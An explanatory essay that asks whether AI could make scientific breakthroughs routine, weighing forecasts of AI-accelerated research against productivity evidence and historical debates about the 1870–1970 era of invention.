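# Could AI make scientific breakthroughs routine? The 1870–1970 era of discovery and the prospects for another

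## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does part of the work of scientific research, and some forecasters expect it to do most of that work soon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI would then be likely to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several similar forecasts by the heads of the large AI companies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era" of discovery within ten years, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects biology and medicine to get through 50 to 100 years of research in 5 to 10.

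A common yardstick for such forecasts is the period from about 1870 to 1970. Gordon (2016), in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, calls it the special century, because life in the United States improved faster then than before or since. Jet engines and antibiotics are the usual examples of what the period produced, because they gave ordinary people things their grandparents could not have bought at any price, such as a flight across an ocean in a few hours or a cure for blood poisoning. Work on both had begun before the Second World War, as Aeon's *Why has human progress ground to a halt* points out, so the war alone cannot explain them.

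### From discovery to use

A discovery is new knowledge about nature or mathematics. An invention is a device, substance or method that works. Diffusion is the spread of an invention into ordinary use. The transistor, the tiny switch from which engineers build computer chips, went through all three stages, and the journalist Jon Gertner traces its history in Science News' *What made the last century's great innovations possible?*.

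In December 1947 John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley, physicists at the American telephone company's Bell Laboratories, found that a current through a slightly impure slice of germanium could act as a very fast switch or amplifier. Discovery and invention came almost together, because the physicists learned how current behaves in such a crystal by building a device that used the behaviour. Daily life hardly changed, since the first transistors were hard to make and had few uses apart from some bulky hearing aids. In 1948 Shockley worked out a different design, the junction transistor, but Texas Instruments and other firms needed until the mid-1950s to turn it into a dependable product. Germanium was also rather rare, and it performed badly in some conditions of heat and damp. In March 1955 the chemist Morris Tanenbaum found a way to use silicon instead. Silicon transistors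 already existed, but his was the first that looked easy to manufacture, which mattered more. In 1959 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng built a transistor with another new design, the MOSFET, and nearly every transistor made today descends from it.

The lag is the number of years between a discovery and the wide use of a technology that rests on it. Its length depends on what counts as wide use. The transistor's lag is a few years if hearing aids count, and several decades if the test is a computer in most homes. Lags also differ between fields. Gertner cites the energy historian Vaclav Smil's point that new energy technologies, which need large, durable systems around them, take far longer than most to reach scale, whereas new software can reach a huge audience almost at once. A lag may also look short if one leaves out earlier research. Companies brought mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 to scale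 within a year, after other researchers had spent many years on the methods.

Inventions can also lead to discoveries, as better microscopes have. Historians now think the engineer Vannevar Bush oversimplified in 1945 when he described basic science as the source of applied research and then products. Some discoveries lead to no invention, or to none that their funders can use. Karl Jansky, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, founded radio astronomy when he detected radio waves from the centre of the Milky Way. The telephone company saw no market for his discovery and moved him to other work.

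A few inventions matter far more than the rest because they spread into most industries, keep improving for decades, and prompt further inventions wherever people adopt them. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. Examples include the transistor, as well as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which head Gordon's list of "Great Inventions". A forecast that AI will bring back the special century may therefore mean that AI will lead to a great many new inventions, or that it will lead to a few general-purpose technologies.

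### Measuring progress by what is left over

Nobody has a good way to count discoveries so that penicillin weighs more than a slightly better paint. Economists therefore tend to look at the far end of the chain, at what an economy can produce. Their usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. As The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* puts it for non-economists, TFP works like a technology multiplier on labour and capital, but nobody observes it directly. It is a remainder. In a simple version, with weights close to the shares of national income that go to capital and to workers:

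TFP growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, the stock of machines and buildings also by 3 per cent, and hours of work by 1 per cent. Capital then accounts for 0.9 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth.

Gordon, who also subtracts the effect of better education, calls TFP the best available proxy for the effect of innovation on growth. It is still rough, because a remainder includes every error in the other terms and depends on output figures that leave out much of what people value. Gordon's example is infant mortality in the United States, which fell from 22 per cent in 1890 to under 1 per cent after 1950, an improvement the national accounts did not directly count. The delay between discovery and use matters more for the present question. A discovery raises TFP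 only once people use what came of it, so rapid TFP growth in one decade may reflect scientific progress made a generation earlier.

### Three meanings of "the pace of discovery"

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed AI researchers on the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds of being broadly right. The wording does not specify how to measure progress, and at least three measures are in common use.

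One measure is results per year, the number of discoveries the world makes regardless of the effort required. Another is results per researcher, a simple form of what economists call research productivity, or progress per unit of research effort. The last is percentage growth in what technology can do, which TFP growth is meant to measure. These measures can move in opposite directions. The numbers below are invented, and "effort" includes the work of AI systems, converted to the equivalent number of human researchers.

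| | Early period | Later period | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Research effort, AI included | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Results per year | 50 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Results per unit of effort | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Results per human researcher | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Level of technology | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Gain in one year | 3 | 6 | 40 |
| Percentage growth | 3% | 2% | 10% |

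Results per year rise fourfold between the early and the later period. If pace means results per year, the great age of discovery never ended, and the only question is whether it can continue. It did end if pace means results per researcher or percentage growth, and the question is then whether it can return. In the last column it has returned strongly by most of these measures. However, each unit of effort there yields a tenth of what it did in the later period, which would look like a collapse if that were the only measure.

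Growth and research productivity have also diverged in real cases. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity per researcher fell steeply even though percentage growth held up.

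MacAskill and Moorhouse have percentage growth in mind. They take TFP growth of 1.25 per cent a year as normal, and a hundred years at that rate multiplies the level of technology by about 3.5. Achieving the same increase in ten years would take growth of about 13 per cent a year. They estimate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade to deliver this. So even in the scenario they call a technology explosion, a unit of research effort would end up adding far less to growth than it does now. AI would speed up progress by supplying so much more research effort that the difficulty of finding ideas mattered less, even though ideas would be no easier to find.

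A team's research productivity can fall in percentage terms even when the team achieves as much as before. Suppose a team of fixed size adds 2 points to the level of technology every year. That is growth of 2 per cent at a level of 100 but 1 per cent at a level of 200, so the team's productivity measured in percentages has halved. Technology may behave this way. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that TFP across many countries and periods rises by roughly equal steps and does not compound. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence of the same pattern in the United States. Philippon dates the last change in the size of the steps to around 1930 and finds American progress stable on this measure. If so, part of the slowdown since 1970 comes from dividing a steady gain by a growing base, and AI has less progress to restore in absolute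 terms than the percentages suggest.

### The argument in six premises

The case that AI could bring another special century, or a faster one, rests on six claims.

1. *The years 1870–1970 saw an unusual burst of discovery.* Gordon's evidence for a special century concerns living standards and TFP, which follow discoveries only after a lag. The dates of the favourite examples are awkward too. According to a review of Gordon's book from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Gordon places commercial air travel and antibiotics in a phase of "evolution" after 1940, when many of the improvements built on inventions of the previous seventy years.

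2. *The burst faded because good research labour became scarce relative to the difficulty of the problems.* The number of scientists did not fall. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay from Google DeepMind, put the growth of the American scientific workforce over half a century at more than sevenfold. The claim is that the problems grew harder faster than the workforce grew.

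3. *AI can supply the missing labour.* Training a scientist takes decades, and there are only so many people with the talent for it. If an AI system can work as a researcher, says the economics writer Noah Smith, then anyone who wants more researchers can build more chips and data centres. Smith (2026), in *A golden age of science is coming*, regards this as the end of the oldest limit on science.

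4. *Nothing else limits discovery tightly.* Researchers also need laboratories, materials, patients for trials, and time for experiments that nobody can hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that all of this will hold progress back, but not by enough to prevent a century's worth in a decade. They expect AI to design much better experiments, to replace some of them with simulations, and to make up for slow fields with very fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science.

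5. *Enough remains to be found.* The mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange remarked that there is only one system of the world to establish, meaning that nobody could repeat Newton's feat. The science writer John Horgan extended the worry to science as a whole in 1996, in a book called *The End of Science*. Smith, who recalls both, thinks AI may meet diminishing returns eventually but expects some extraordinary decades first.

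6. *Discoveries will reach use.* Someone has to do for each of them what Tanenbaum, Atalla and Kahng did for the transistor, and then customers, hospitals and regulators have to accept the result.

Different conclusions require different premises. AI will make discoveries far more frequent if it can supply the labour, nothing else severely limits research, and plenty is left to find (premises 3, 4 and 5). That forecast could be correct even if the history is quite wrong. Calling the result a *return* also requires premise 1, that there was a burst of discovery to return to. The conclusion that ordinary life will change as it did between 1870 and 1970 requires premises 3 to 6, and premise 6 may be the hardest to establish. None of the six premises, alone or combined, implies that discovery will become predictable. A thousand times more research might produce many more breakthroughs without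 anyone being able to tell in advance which problems would be solved, when, or at what cost.

No forecast strictly requires premise 2, but it is the main historical reason to think that more labour is the right remedy. If the pace fell because the best ideas had already been found, or because trials and approvals had grown slower, cheap researchers would not address the cause. Premise 4 could also be false even if premise 2 is true. Labour may well be the scarcest input in a world with about ten million researchers, but laboratories may be scarcer in a world with the equivalent of a billion. A restaurant short of cooks gains a lot from a second cook but very little from a fiftieth, who has to wait for the oven. There are already some signs of a queue for laboratory tests. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind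 and MIT that found heavy use of AI among researchers but less help with laboratory work. Nearly half of the researchers in the study reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

Premise 3 is no longer only a forecast. In late 2026 AI systems write software, prove new theorems, read whole literatures, propose hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the resulting data. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, review systems that join these steps into one continuous process, though they expect people to go on choosing the problems and judging the answers. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 AI agents at Anthropic searched a huge DNA database and, mostly on their own, found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles the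 gene-editing tool CRISPR. This is a discovery in the strict sense but so far nothing more, because Anthropic's own experts do not know what the system does. Manyika (2026), who oversees research at Google, concedes in *Introductory Notes* that announcements in this field have included overstatement, false claims and simulated breakthroughs that failed in reality.

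## What routine discovery would mean

A breakthrough makes many further discoveries possible or removes a long-standing obstacle. The enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found may be a breakthrough, as CRISPR was, or it may remain one more entry in a database. The definition doesn't specify how much further discovery a result must make possible before it counts, and whether AI could make breakthroughs common depends a good deal on that threshold.

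### Relative and absolute breakthroughs

If breakthroughs are defined relatively, as the best 1 per cent of each year's results, they can never become common, because the other 99 per cent will fall short however good they are. The Nobel prizes are stricter still, because the sciences would get only three a year even if science moved ten times as fast.

Alternatively, we can define a breakthrough in absolute terms, as a result that would have counted as major at a fixed date, such as 2020. Suppose a field published 10,000 results that year, and people regarded the best 100 as breakthroughs. The weakest of those 100 sets the standard. Ten years later, the field publishes 100,000 results. By the relative definition, 1,000 of them are breakthroughs, whatever their quality. By the absolute definition, there may be 5,000 breakthroughs if AI has made the work better as well as more plentiful, or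 still only 100 if all the extra results are minor. We cannot tell these two outcomes apart from a relative count, such as a list of each year's most-cited papers.

The AI forecasts require the absolute sense of "routine" because they compare future progress with a fixed amount of past progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, expect a century's progress in a decade.

An absolute standard can also be too easy to meet. In 1950 nobody knew the three-dimensional structure of any protein, and John Kendrew and Max Perutz shared a Nobel prize in 1962 for working out the first two. If we still used the standards of 1950, every new protein structure would be a major discovery and breakthroughs would have been routine for decades, which hardly anyone would accept. A chemist of 1950 would marvel at a new structure mainly because of everything other people had found in between. A better standard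 fixes how much a result must add to what people knew just before it, including the further work it makes possible. The first protein structure added far more than the hundred-thousandth. Nobody can measure this exactly, but a forecaster who promises a century of progress must have some such standard in mind.

Counting items instead of steps can produce startling figures. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes GNoME, a system his teams at Google DeepMind built to predict stable crystals. It proposed 380,000 materials that might be stable enough to use, which the company equated to 800 years of scientific progress. That may be a fair count at the old rate of discovery. But chemists still have to make and test the promising materials, as Kohli says, and one more stable crystal seldom leads to other discoveries.

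### Three tests of routine

Discovery would be routine if large steps came often, took a predictable amount of time and money, and did not depend on rare talent or luck. A routine train service similarly runs often, keeps to a timetable and does not need a brilliant driver. A field can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, so even a steady supply of large steps would not necessarily be routine.

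Genome sequencing passed the test of predictability first. The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, cost roughly 3 billion dollars and finished about two years early, but it happened only once. Today a technician can sequence a person's genome in about a day for hundreds of dollars, which passes all three tests. But only the sequencing is routine. Working out how cells use the genome, and what a small change in it does, is still among the hardest problems in biology.

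By contrast, laboratories were already solving protein structures frequently, at more than ten thousand a year by 2020, but the work was unpredictable. A single structure could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli, and even a skilled team might fail to solve a difficult one. Biologists had tried for about fifty years to calculate a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids instead. DeepMind's first AlphaFold, in 2018, beat every other program at this but was too inaccurate to be useful. A redesigned AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy in 2020, and a free database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Someone with no training in crystallography can look one up in a minute. At least where a prediction is good enough to replace an experiment, finding a structure now takes almost no time, money or talent.

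Building AlphaFold was far from routine. It took several years, a complete redesign and an exceptional team, and two of its makers won a share of a Nobel prize for it. Kohli also lists what made the problem suitable for AI: a huge number of possible answers to search, a clear measure of success, and a large stock of known structures to learn from. Researchers had built up that stock over decades through slow experiments.

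The search for planets around other stars looks similar. The 1995 discovery of the first one orbiting a star like the Sun made Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz famous. Astronomers have now confirmed more than 6,000. Once early surveys had shown how common planets are, astronomers could also estimate how many a new telescope would find, although not around which stars.

People in each of the three fields learned to ask one question repeatedly: what is this genome's sequence, what is this protein's shape, or does this star have a planet? Each answer is new, but the method and the check stay the same. It is much harder to see how a question that comes up only once could become routine in this way.

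A finding that answers no question anyone had asked, such as penicillin, is a harder case still. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson of Bell Laboratories could not get rid of a faint hiss in a radio antenna, even after checking the equipment and removing the pigeons nesting in it. The hiss was radiation left over from the early universe. This discovery fails every test, although luck mattered less than it seems, because physicists at Princeton were already building an instrument to look for the same radiation. Someone would probably have found it without that luck, which mainly determined who did and in which year.

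AI can replace some luck with search. In 2019 Regina Barzilay's team at MIT trained a model to recognise antibiotics and ran it through a digital library of known molecules. Within hours, Kohli reports, it had picked out an abandoned diabetes drug that also kills resistant bacteria. Previously, someone would have had to test that drug on bacteria by chance. This kind of search works only when there is a list of candidates and a way to score them.

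More research would also bring more accidental discoveries, and their yearly total would become more predictable as their number grew. Suppose that one project in 10,000 leads to an important lucky find. If the world runs 40,000 projects a year, it can expect about four such finds, and two or six would not be unusual. With 4 million projects it can expect about 400, and the total will seldom fall outside the range from 360 to 440. The typical deviation is the square root of the expected number, so as a share of that number it falls from a half to a twentieth. A government could then plan on a certain number of surprises a year without knowing what they would be, much as an insurer plans for fires. The calculation assumes that the projects are independent. A million copies of one AI model may all overlook the same thing, in which case there would be fewer surprises than calculated, and their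 number would vary more from year to year.

### When discoveries stop looking like discoveries

A newly sequenced genome or a newly detected planet is a discovery, because it is new knowledge about nature, but hardly anyone calls it one. Researchers tend to keep the word for results that surprise them, and results produced on schedule by a standard procedure don't. If AI made larger results just as regular, people might well stop calling those discoveries too. People could then complain more often that nobody makes great discoveries any more, even as science sped up by an absolute standard.

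*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), an essay the head of OpenAI wrote in June 2025 (Fortune, 2026), describes this change in expectations in a widely quoted sentence: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Table stakes are the minimum a player needs to join the game. The sentence ends a passage on how quickly people get used to AI. At first they are amazed that a program can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. This is a claim about human psychology, and it would hold even if AI never discovered anything.

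Altman's forecasts about science need their own evidence. His essay predicted that systems able to reach novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, which they did, and suggested that AI might one day do a decade's research in a year or even a month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the psychological claim in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objecting that people are used to AI mostly in the sense that they ignore it. They pick up a few easy uses and do not notice how much else it can do. If so, a discovery may seem ordinary because few people have looked at it closely, which would also slow its adoption.

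### Earlier claims that invention had become routine

Thomas Edison moved into a new laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in the spring of 1876. He promised a small invention every ten days and "a big thing" about twice a year. *Building the Lab*, from the Thomas A. Edison Papers at Rutgers University, describes a machine shop on the ground floor, a scientific and chemical laboratory above it, and a staff of two experimenters and three machinists.

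Edison's promise amounts to about ten big things and 180 minor ones over five years, which can be roughly checked. The Thomas A. Edison Papers credit those years at Menlo Park with a telephone transmitter, the phonograph and the first system of incandescent electric lighting. Three is well short of ten, though still an exceptional record. For minor inventions, the Papers list 170 patents for which Edison signed an application between October 1868 and the end of 1879. That averages one every 24 days, but the period includes more than seven years before the move to Menlo Park, and Edison did not patent everything immediately.

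Edison's laboratory could not reliably predict its discoveries. In the autumn of 1878 Edison announced that he would solve the problem of electric light within weeks, and the price of gas shares fell. Invention & Technology's *New Light on Edison's Light* traces the work that followed through the laboratory's notebooks. The first lamps used a platinum wire with a regulator to cut the current before the wire melted, and they flickered, melted or broke. Around the end of the year the team realised that a practical system needed high-resistance lamps, since low-resistance ones would draw large currents and require a ruinously expensive amount of copper in the mains. This made the platinum problem worse. In October 1879, more than a year after Edison's announcement, the team turned to carbon, a step nobody had planned. Other inventors had given up carbon because it burned away, but it now lasted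 thanks to the very good vacuum pumps the laboratory had built in the hope of saving the platinum lamp.

Edison's laboratory still needed talent. He testified that "suggestions generally came from me", according to the Thomas A. Edison Papers. *History and Invention*, the introduction to a scholarly history of the lamp, warns against seeing Edison as a modern research manager and calls the search for the lamp a "plunge into the unknown".

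Half a century later, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the idea its best-known form in *The Nineteenth Century* (1925). He argued that the century's greatest invention was "the invention of the method of invention", meaning that people had learned how to turn a scientific idea into a working product by "disciplined attack upon one difficulty after another". Whitehead gave most of the credit to Germany's technological schools and universities, which trained professionals in large numbers, so that progress no longer had to wait for an occasional genius or a lucky thought. His claim was more about the past than the future, and it relates mainly to the third test.

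Whitehead's account has held up well as a description of steady progress. Research became a profession and has continued ever since. But Whitehead also saw a limit. In the last twenty years of the nineteenth century, systematic research advanced rapidly in every branch of science but stayed within the accepted ideas of each. The break with those ideas began with X-rays in 1895 and continued with quantum theory in 1900 and relativity in 1905. Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays by accident, and Max Planck, who began quantum theory reluctantly, were both professors in the German system. Albert Einstein was a clerk in the Swiss patent office. Professional science therefore produced some of the people who overturned its accepted ideas, but no university had planned the break.

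In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter went further, writing in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that "innovation itself is being reduced to routine". He argued that teams of trained specialists now turned out what a firm required and made it work in predictable ways, and that they could calculate what had once taken a flash of genius. In his view, the entrepreneur's role was to push new things through against resistance. He predicted that if committees could do that, entrepreneurs would become obsolete, as armoured knights had, the business class that depends on them would lose its function, and capitalism would give way to some form of socialism.

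The specialists took over much of the work, as Schumpeter expected, but the entrepreneurs stayed. Well-known founders built most of today's leading AI companies. The socialist economies proved poor at routine innovation. In *Entrepreneurship, Innovation and Growth*, Baumol (2002) points out that a Soviet manager who stopped production to install a better process risked missing the year's target, and that success would bring a higher target the next year.

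The economist William Baumol took up Schumpeter's argument without its political conclusion. He argued in *The Free-Market Innovation Machine* (2002) that routine innovation is what makes capitalism grow. Large firms in industries such as computers and pharmaceuticals compete mainly through new products, and a firm that falls behind may not survive. Waiting for an independent inventor with a good idea is too risky, so these firms budget for research as they do for advertising or machinery, and decide in advance what their laboratories should try to invent. By the time the book appeared, private industry accounted for some 70 per cent of American research and development spending.

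These firms have made research effort more routine than its results. A pharmaceutical company can plan its research spending years ahead, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Baumol accepts that research pays off less predictably than a new factory but treats this as a difference of degree. That seems right for the small improvements that make up most corporate research. Moore's law is the best evidence for his view, since chipmakers kept to a timetable for decades, although they needed more and more researchers to do so.

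Baumol himself treats large steps differently. The later article conjectures that most revolutionary ideas come from independent inventors and new firms, while large companies make them reliable and easy to use. It cites a list by the economist F. M. Scherer that includes the incandescent lamp, alternating current and the turbojet. But Scherer compiled the list from inventions that newcomers had introduced, so it cannot show what share came from anyone else. The transistor, for example, came from the laboratory of a telephone monopoly. Baumol also warns against dismissing small improvements. The first computers were feeble and enormously expensive, and nearly all the computing power people have today came from later refinements. If AI made only this kind of innovation cheaper, it could still change daily life greatly without producing many breakthroughs.

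### AI as a method of invention

Economists use Whitehead's phrase "the invention of the method of invention" for any tool or practice that makes many later inventions easier, such as the microscope or the industrial laboratory. Most innovations raise productivity while they spread and then stop adding to growth once everyone has them. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) single out general-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention as having longer-lasting effects.

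An idea production function, an equation that links new knowledge to research effort and to existing knowledge, helps to explain the difference. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, use a common version:

new ideas per year = ω × A × S

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of scientists, and ω (omega) is their productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, ω × S. Suppose knowledge grows 2 per cent a year and living standards grow equally fast. After 50 years, living standards are 2.7 times as high as at the start. An ordinary innovation that makes everyone 10 per cent richer once raises that multiple to about 3. A new method of invention that doubles ω raises growth to 4 per cent a year and the multiple to about 7. Agrawal and colleagues would call such a doubling transformational, though it is far below what MacAskill and Moorhouse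 expect.

The equation optimistically assumes that ω stays at the level the new method sets. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has been falling for a long time. If it keeps falling, a single improvement in method produces a burst of faster growth that gradually fades, and only a method that keeps improving can sustain the pace. AI may be such a method, since AI researchers use it to build better AI.

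The dispute over whether AI belongs in this class predates today's chatbots. In 2018 Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, separated robotics, which mostly automates existing tasks, from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. They argued that deep learning could become a general-purpose method of invention, and they found a marked shift towards applied research on learning systems after 2009. That shift shows that researchers were adopting the method, but not that they discovered more with it. Cockburn and colleagues also expected companies to race for control of the important datasets, which could keep the method from being widely available.

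The economist Daron Acemoglu was more sceptical in 2024, estimating that AI would add at most 0.66 per cent to TFP over ten years, a figure quoted by Agrawal and colleagues. He deliberately left out any revolution in the process of science because large advances of that sort seemed unlikely within the decade. Since the estimate assumes this, it is not evidence against AI as a method of invention. Agrawal and colleagues reply that AI is already changing how scientists search for ideas and designs, and their main example is AlphaFold.

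In newer research on companies, Acharya, Shao and Xu find that firms that adopt AI later spend more on research and development, but not on buildings and machines, and become more productive. They estimate that adopters raise the productivity of the whole economy by about 1.5 per cent in a typical year after adoption, more than twice the gain Acemoglu allowed over a decade, though the two methods differ greatly. The extra research spending would be expected if AI helped firms to invent. But firms can also become more productive through the modest improvements that Baumol described, so the finding is only weak evidence about breakthroughs.

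Much of the remaining disagreement concerns judgement, the ability to tell which questions matter and which explanations are plausible when there is little data. Agrawal and colleagues assume that this will stay hard for AI for about ten years, so they treat AI as a tool that makes human scientists more productive. In mathematics, part of that assumption turned out to be wrong after barely a year, when AI systems proved theorems that specialists had long been unable to prove. Proving a hard theorem is a one-off problem, unlike predicting the shape of one more protein. But a proof can be checked reliably and with fairly little effort, which is not true of the answers to most one-off questions in a laboratory.

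## Was 1870–1970 an era of discovery?

In 1870, a working-class American family carried water in from outside, heated it over an open hearth and bathed in a kitchen tub, sometimes only once a month. By 1940, 94 per cent of homes in American cities had water and sewer pipes, nearly all had electricity, and more than half had central heating and a refrigerator. Gordon (2016) bases his argument on changes like these in *The end of economic growth*, an extract from his book on the special century. An American baby could expect to live to 45 at the start of the century and to 72 at the end. The car freed the quarter of American farmland that had grown feed for horses.

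Gordon traces these changes to a cluster of "Great Inventions" in the late nineteenth century. Gordon's earlier article *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870* (1999) sorts inventions from that time and the early twentieth century into four groups. Electricity led to motors, electric light and household appliances. The internal combustion engine led to cars, aircraft, suburbs and supermarkets. Chemists learned to rearrange molecules into plastics, petrochemicals and drugs. The fourth group includes the telephone, radio, film and television. Gordon would add running water and sewers to a list based on welfare, since they did more for health and comfort than for productivity.

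Hardly anything on this list is a discovery in the strict sense. Hans Christian Ørsted and Michael Faraday had made the main discoveries behind the electrical industry by 1831, and a supermarket depends more on cars and refrigerators than on any new fact about nature.

Gordon argues that after 1970 rapid progress continued only in entertainment, communication and information technology, which together made up about 7 per cent of American spending in 2014. *American Growth Has Slowed Down. Get Used to It* (Gordon, 2016) illustrates the slowdown with kitchens. The kitchen of 1900 had no electric appliances, but a cook from 1950 would recognise nearly everything in a modern one except the microwave oven.

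### Productivity peaked long after the inventions

The productivity figures support the idea of a special century less clearly than the changes in kitchens do. The table combines Gordon's figures for growth in output per hour with his TFP estimates, as quoted in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017). The last column shows the TFP rates compounded over each period.

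| Period | Output per hour, growth per year | TFP, growth per year | TFP at the end, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | 0.46% | 1.15 |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82% | 1.89% | 2.55 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | 0.64% | 1.32 |

TFP growth stands out only in the second half of the special century. TFP grew more slowly between 1890 and 1920, when Americans were installing the first power stations and building the first cars, than it has since 1970. Gordon adopts an explanation by the economic historian Paul David. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in Manhattan in 1882, but electricity did not bring a surge in factory productivity until the early 1920s. Engineers needed that time to perfect the machinery, and electricity had to become much cheaper. Cars also arrived too late to matter before 1920. Americans had registered only 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900, compared with 26.8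 million in 1930.

Economists disagree about when productivity growth peaked. Gordon's 1999 article, which used older data, shows it rising from 0.56 per cent a year in 1871–1891 to 2.35 per cent in 1950–1964, then falling to 0.67 per cent by 1988–1996, a pattern he called "one big wave". Using newer data, he later emphasized a leap between 1929 and 1950. The economic historian Alexander Field considers the 1930s the most technologically progressive decade of the century. Bakker and colleagues, who measured improvements in workers' education more carefully, put TFP growth at 1.86 per cent in 1929–1941, 1.98 per cent in 1948–1960 and 2.21 per cent in 1960–1973. All these estimates place the peak at least one generation, and possibly three, after the Great Inventions.

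The Great Inventions also did not produce all the growth. Bakker and colleagues divided the American economy into 38 sectors and found that the industries linked to those inventions produced just under 40 per cent of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The share could rise to 55 per cent in the 1930s if it included the benefits that electricity brought to other industries. Much of the rest came from sectors such as construction, farming and food processing. Gordon himself attributes part of the growth in the 1930s and 1940s to trade unions, shorter working hours and what factories learned from war production. The number of machine tools in American industry doubled between 1940 and 1945, and the government paid for much of the new capacity.

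A further reason not to measure discovery by productivity is that a country's productivity can grow quickly without the country making more discoveries. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) reports that between 1950 and 1970 output per hour grew by 2.61 per cent a year in the United States, 4.76 per cent in Western Europe and 6.71 per cent in Japan and its richer neighbours. Gordon attributes the difference to rebuilding after the war and to the late adoption of inventions that Americans had been using for decades.

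### Rival dates for the great age

Smil, the energy historian, places the foundations of the modern world between 1867 and 1914, and regards the 1880s as perhaps the most inventive decade. That decade produced power stations, practical electric motors, the steam turbine, the petrol car, the gramophone and cheap aluminium. Most of Smil's period falls before Gordon's productivity figures begin to rise because Smil dates fundamental techniques by when they first appeared.

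The science writer Hanlon, in *The golden quarter*, chooses 1945 to 1971. Hanlon's list includes the contraceptive pill, computers, nuclear power, television, antibiotics and space travel, as well as civil rights, feminism, pop music and the end of colonial empires. Many of the technologies were older. Television was on air before the war, and physicists had split the uranium atom by the end of 1938. Hanlon allows for this by counting anything that "came about, or had its seeds sown" in the period, but that includes both new ideas and old ones that had finally become cheap. The social movements are not discoveries, though they matter a great deal to how people live. A reply in Gizmodo objects that progress was incremental even then, which is true of most of the technologies but does not show how large the increments were.

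The writers disagree less than they seem to, because each is dating something different. Smil dates the inventions, Gordon's TFP figures reflect their effect on production, and Hanlon's quarter-century is roughly when ordinary families in rich countries came to enjoy them. The midpoint of Smil's period is about 1890, and the midpoint of Gordon's half-century of fast TFP growth is 1945, 55 years later.

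### Why "most technologies came from 1870–1970" proves little

Most twentieth-century technologies may well rest on discoveries made between 1870 and 1970. People often cite this as evidence of a great age of discovery, but it would be true even if there had been no such age.

The 1870–1970 window contains 70 of the twentieth century's 100 years. If discoveries arrived at a steady rate and came into use at once, 70 per cent of the century's new technologies would come from the window.

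The lag between discovery and use makes the coincidence stronger. Suppose the world makes one useful discovery every year, and each takes 30 years to reach wide use. The technology that spreads in 1900 then comes from a discovery made in 1870, and the one that spreads in 2000 comes from a discovery made in 1970. Every technology adopted during the twentieth century comes from a discovery made between 1870 and 1970, even though no year is more inventive than another.

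A different lag moves the period from which the discoveries come. With a lag of 15 years it runs from 1885 to 1985, and the last 15 years of it fall outside the window. With a lag of 50 years it runs from 1850 to 1950, and the first 20 years fall outside. For any lag up to 130 years the rule is:

share from 1870–1970, in per cent = 100 − the difference between the lag and 30 years

If lags vary, the overall share is the average of the shares for each lag. For example, if a third of technologies take 15 years, a third take 30 and a third take 50, then 88 per cent of twentieth-century technologies would come from the window.

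The share also barely changes with the rate of discovery during 1870–1970, which is what we want to know. Instead of a steady rate, the last two columns below assume that people make discoveries twice as often during 1870–1970 as before and after, or half as often.

| Lag | Source of technologies adopted 1900–2000 | Share from 1870–1970: steady rate | Twice the rate in the window | Half the rate in the window |
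|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1885–1985 | 85% | 92% | 74% |
| 30 years | 1870–1970 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 1850–1950 | 80% | 89% | 67% |

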